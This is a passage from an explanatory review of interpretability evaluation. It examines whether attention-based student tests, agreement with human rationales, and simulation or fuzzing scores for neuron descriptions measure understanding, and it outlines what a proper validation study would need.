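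One objection is that attention has an unfair advantage when students learn by copying it into their own attention weights. Pruthi and colleagues reply that it also did well when students only predicted which tokens were marked, including for the recurrent student, which has no attention layer. This is a good reply, but much of the recurrent student's gain didn't depend on which tokens were marked. With 4,000 reviews, attention raised its agreement with the teacher from 71.1% to 78.1%, while random tokens raised it to 75.8%, about two thirds of the same gain.

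Another objection is that attention may have taught the students about film reviews rather than about the teacher. Words like *dull* help any classifier, and since the teacher is usually right, a student that gets better at judging reviews will also agree with the teacher more often. But a student that always gave the correct label would agree with the teacher on only 93.5% of reviews. The BERT-base student trained with attention agreed on 96.6%, so it must have repeated the teacher's mistake on at least 3.1% of reviews, nearly half of the teacher's mistakes. Without explanations, the minimum is 1.4%. Attention thus seems to have passed on something specific to the teacher.

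But that argument applies only to the BERT students, which resemble the teacher and may be prone to the same mistakes. The recurrent student is very different from the teacher, but its agreement never reached 93.5%, so its improvement could come entirely from classifying reviews more accurately. The BERT-large result partly addresses both objections, since BERT-large is a different model from the teacher and its agreement exceeded 93.5%.

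Pruthi and colleagues also ran the test with people. Thirty crowdworkers studied 40 reviews with the teacher's outputs and explanations, then predicted its outputs for 20 new reviews, half of which the teacher had got wrong. Average accuracy was 69% with attention, 68% with LIME and 75% with random tokens. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with only 30 people split among three groups, the study could have detected only a very large effect. It provides no evidence that people benefited from the attention marks that helped BERT.

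These experiments support the view that attention marks contain information about a classifier that another network can extract from thousands of examples. A person who looks at a few heatmaps has far fewer examples to learn from and may not be able to extract the same information.

### Agreement with human rationales

Some explainability scores reward explanations that mark the words people would choose, as with gSMILE's keywords. If such agreement went along with faithfulness, it would be a cheap substitute for tests on the model. Basu and Chakraborty checked this for sentence pairs on which people had marked the words that justify the answer. They measured agreement as the overlap between the two sets of words,

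$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|R_{\text{method}} \cap R_{\text{human}}|}{|R_{\text{method}} \cup R_{\text{human}}|}$$

If a heatmap marks five words, a person marks three, and two of the words are the same, the overlap is two out of six distinct words, or 0.33. Across texts, the correlation between this overlap and ICE's win rate, which compares a rationale with random sets of words, was always between −0.04 and 0.04 for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral.

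With about 400 texts per model, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so it could have missed a weaker one. But even a correlation of 0.14 would mean that agreement with people accounts for only 2% of the variation in win rates, too little to be of practical use.

The true relationship could be somewhat stronger than that if the measurements are noisy, because noise pulls correlations towards zero. If only half of the variation in each measure were real, a true correlation of 0.28 would appear as 0.14. The study also compared texts rather than methods, so methods that agree better with people might still be more faithful on average, even if agreement doesn't predict whether a particular heatmap is faithful. The result comes from a single dataset, but it gives no support to using human agreement as a test of faithfulness.

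### Descriptions of internal features

Scores for mechanistic explanations face a similar problem. A circuit built from features is only as understandable as the descriptions of those features, and a large model has far too many for people to check. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an automated method for single neurons, which researchers later applied to features from sparse autoencoders. A language model looks at texts on which a neuron is active and writes a description, such as "words for relatives". Another model, the simulator, reads only the description and new texts, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat{a}_t$ and the true ones $a_t$:

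$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The scale of the simulator's predictions doesn't affect the score. If the true activations are 0, 8 and 0 and the simulator predicts 0, 5 and 0, the score is a perfect 1.

Fuzzing, an alternative that takes less compute, involves marking some tokens in a text and asking a model whether they fit the description. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on examples that fit and its accuracy on examples that don't. Random guessing gives a score of 0.5.

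*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) showed that simple rules can score high on such tests without using the description. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores fuzzing results for GPT-2 small. Its example texts are 17 tokens long, cut so that the feature's strongest activation usually falls on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 500 randomly chosen features. The language models that had read the descriptions averaged 0.838.

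Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from its code. If the marks in the non-fitting examples fell at random positions, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead would no longer be statistically clear. But another rule, which uses only the number of marks, scored 0.969, because non-fitting examples had 3.6 marks on average and fitting ones had 1.9.

OpenAI's original data allow a different shortcut. They mix the texts that activate a neuron most strongly with random ones, and list the five strongest first. For 400 neurons, predicting activity on every token of the first five texts and none elsewhere gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 working from the descriptions. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so it can't have used this shortcut. The comparison shows that a simulator can get a fairly good score by recognising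 which texts activate a neuron, even if it can't tell which words in them do.

Chen's results don't show that the language models took shortcuts. The middle-token rule gives the wrong answer in only 16 fuzzing examples per model, and the models rarely followed it in those. It is unclear whether they used the number of marks.

To remove the position cue, Chen cut longer texts at random points. One commercial model then scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between features, averaged over 49 features. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. So the descriptions contain information about when the features are active. The commercial model had scored higher, 0.478, on Neuronpedia's texts, but those texts also differed in length and in the share of random examples.

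The ranking of features changed less than the scores did. The rank correlation between the two sets of texts was 0.73, and Chen's preplanned test did not show that the position cue had reordered the features. The test used only one scoring model and 49 features, so it can't rule out reordering. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score that a rule can get without the description. For example, a fuzzing score of 0.84 seems good on its own but is lower than the 0.97 that a rule gets by counting marks.

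Even a score free of shortcuts would show only that someone can predict when a feature is active, not what the feature does to the output. Chen cites Huang and colleagues, who found in 2023 that a description can have a high simulation score and still miss a neuron's causal role. Chen also cites Heap and colleagues, who found in 2026 that such metrics give good scores to features from transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.

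Circuit scores are more relevant to knowledge of the mechanism because they test whether the proposed components reproduce the behaviour, but they don't test whether anyone can explain how the components do it. The evidence on control consists mostly of single cases. In one, Kamath and colleagues removed a feature and Claude stopped repeating *Sally*. A successful intervention supports the explanation behind it, but doesn't show that higher-scoring explanations lead to more successful interventions.

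### What a validation study would need

To show that an explainability score measures understanding, researchers would have to fix the score and all its settings in advance. They would also need a measure of understanding that doesn't share components with the score. Pruthi and colleagues found that LIME ranked first on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, although it barely helped most of their student models. They attribute the ranking to how LIME fits its explanations to texts with missing words, which resemble the texts that the two scores use.

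The right test depends on what "understanding" means. If it means predicting what a model will do, people could forecast its answers to questions that have no correct answer, as in Mills and colleagues' test, without seeing explanations during the test. If it means knowing the mechanism, they could try to identify a rule that researchers had planted in the model. If it means being able to control the model, they could propose a change to it, and the researchers would check whether the change had the intended effect and no others. Each test would need a comparison group that received random explanations and another that received none.

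Finally, the score and the measure of understanding would have to rise and fall together across methods and models. Each combination of a method and a model provides one data point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, a study would need about 29 combinations, for example six methods on five models. For a correlation of 0.3, it would need about 85. Because combinations that share a model or a method are not independent, as these figures assume, a study would actually need more.

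Such a study would be expensive. Mills and colleagues' ten participants worked a total of 400 hours on five conditions with a single model, or 80 hours per condition. At that rate, 30 combinations would take 2,400 hours, and even with 80 hours per condition, Mills and colleagues couldn't distinguish any of their methods from the control. Using language models as participants would cost far less, but Hong and Roth's results suggest that language models benefit from explanations much more than people do.

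None of the studies described here meets all of these requirements. Pruthi and colleagues come closest, since they compared the rankings from sufficiency and comprehensiveness with the rankings from their student test. The average Kendall's τ was 0.39, so the rankings put about 70% of pairs of methods in the same order. But they ranked at most nine kinds of explanation, including random tokens, and with so few, a single τ of that size would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The students in that comparison were models. Only three kinds of explanation were tested on people, which is too few for a meaningful correlation.
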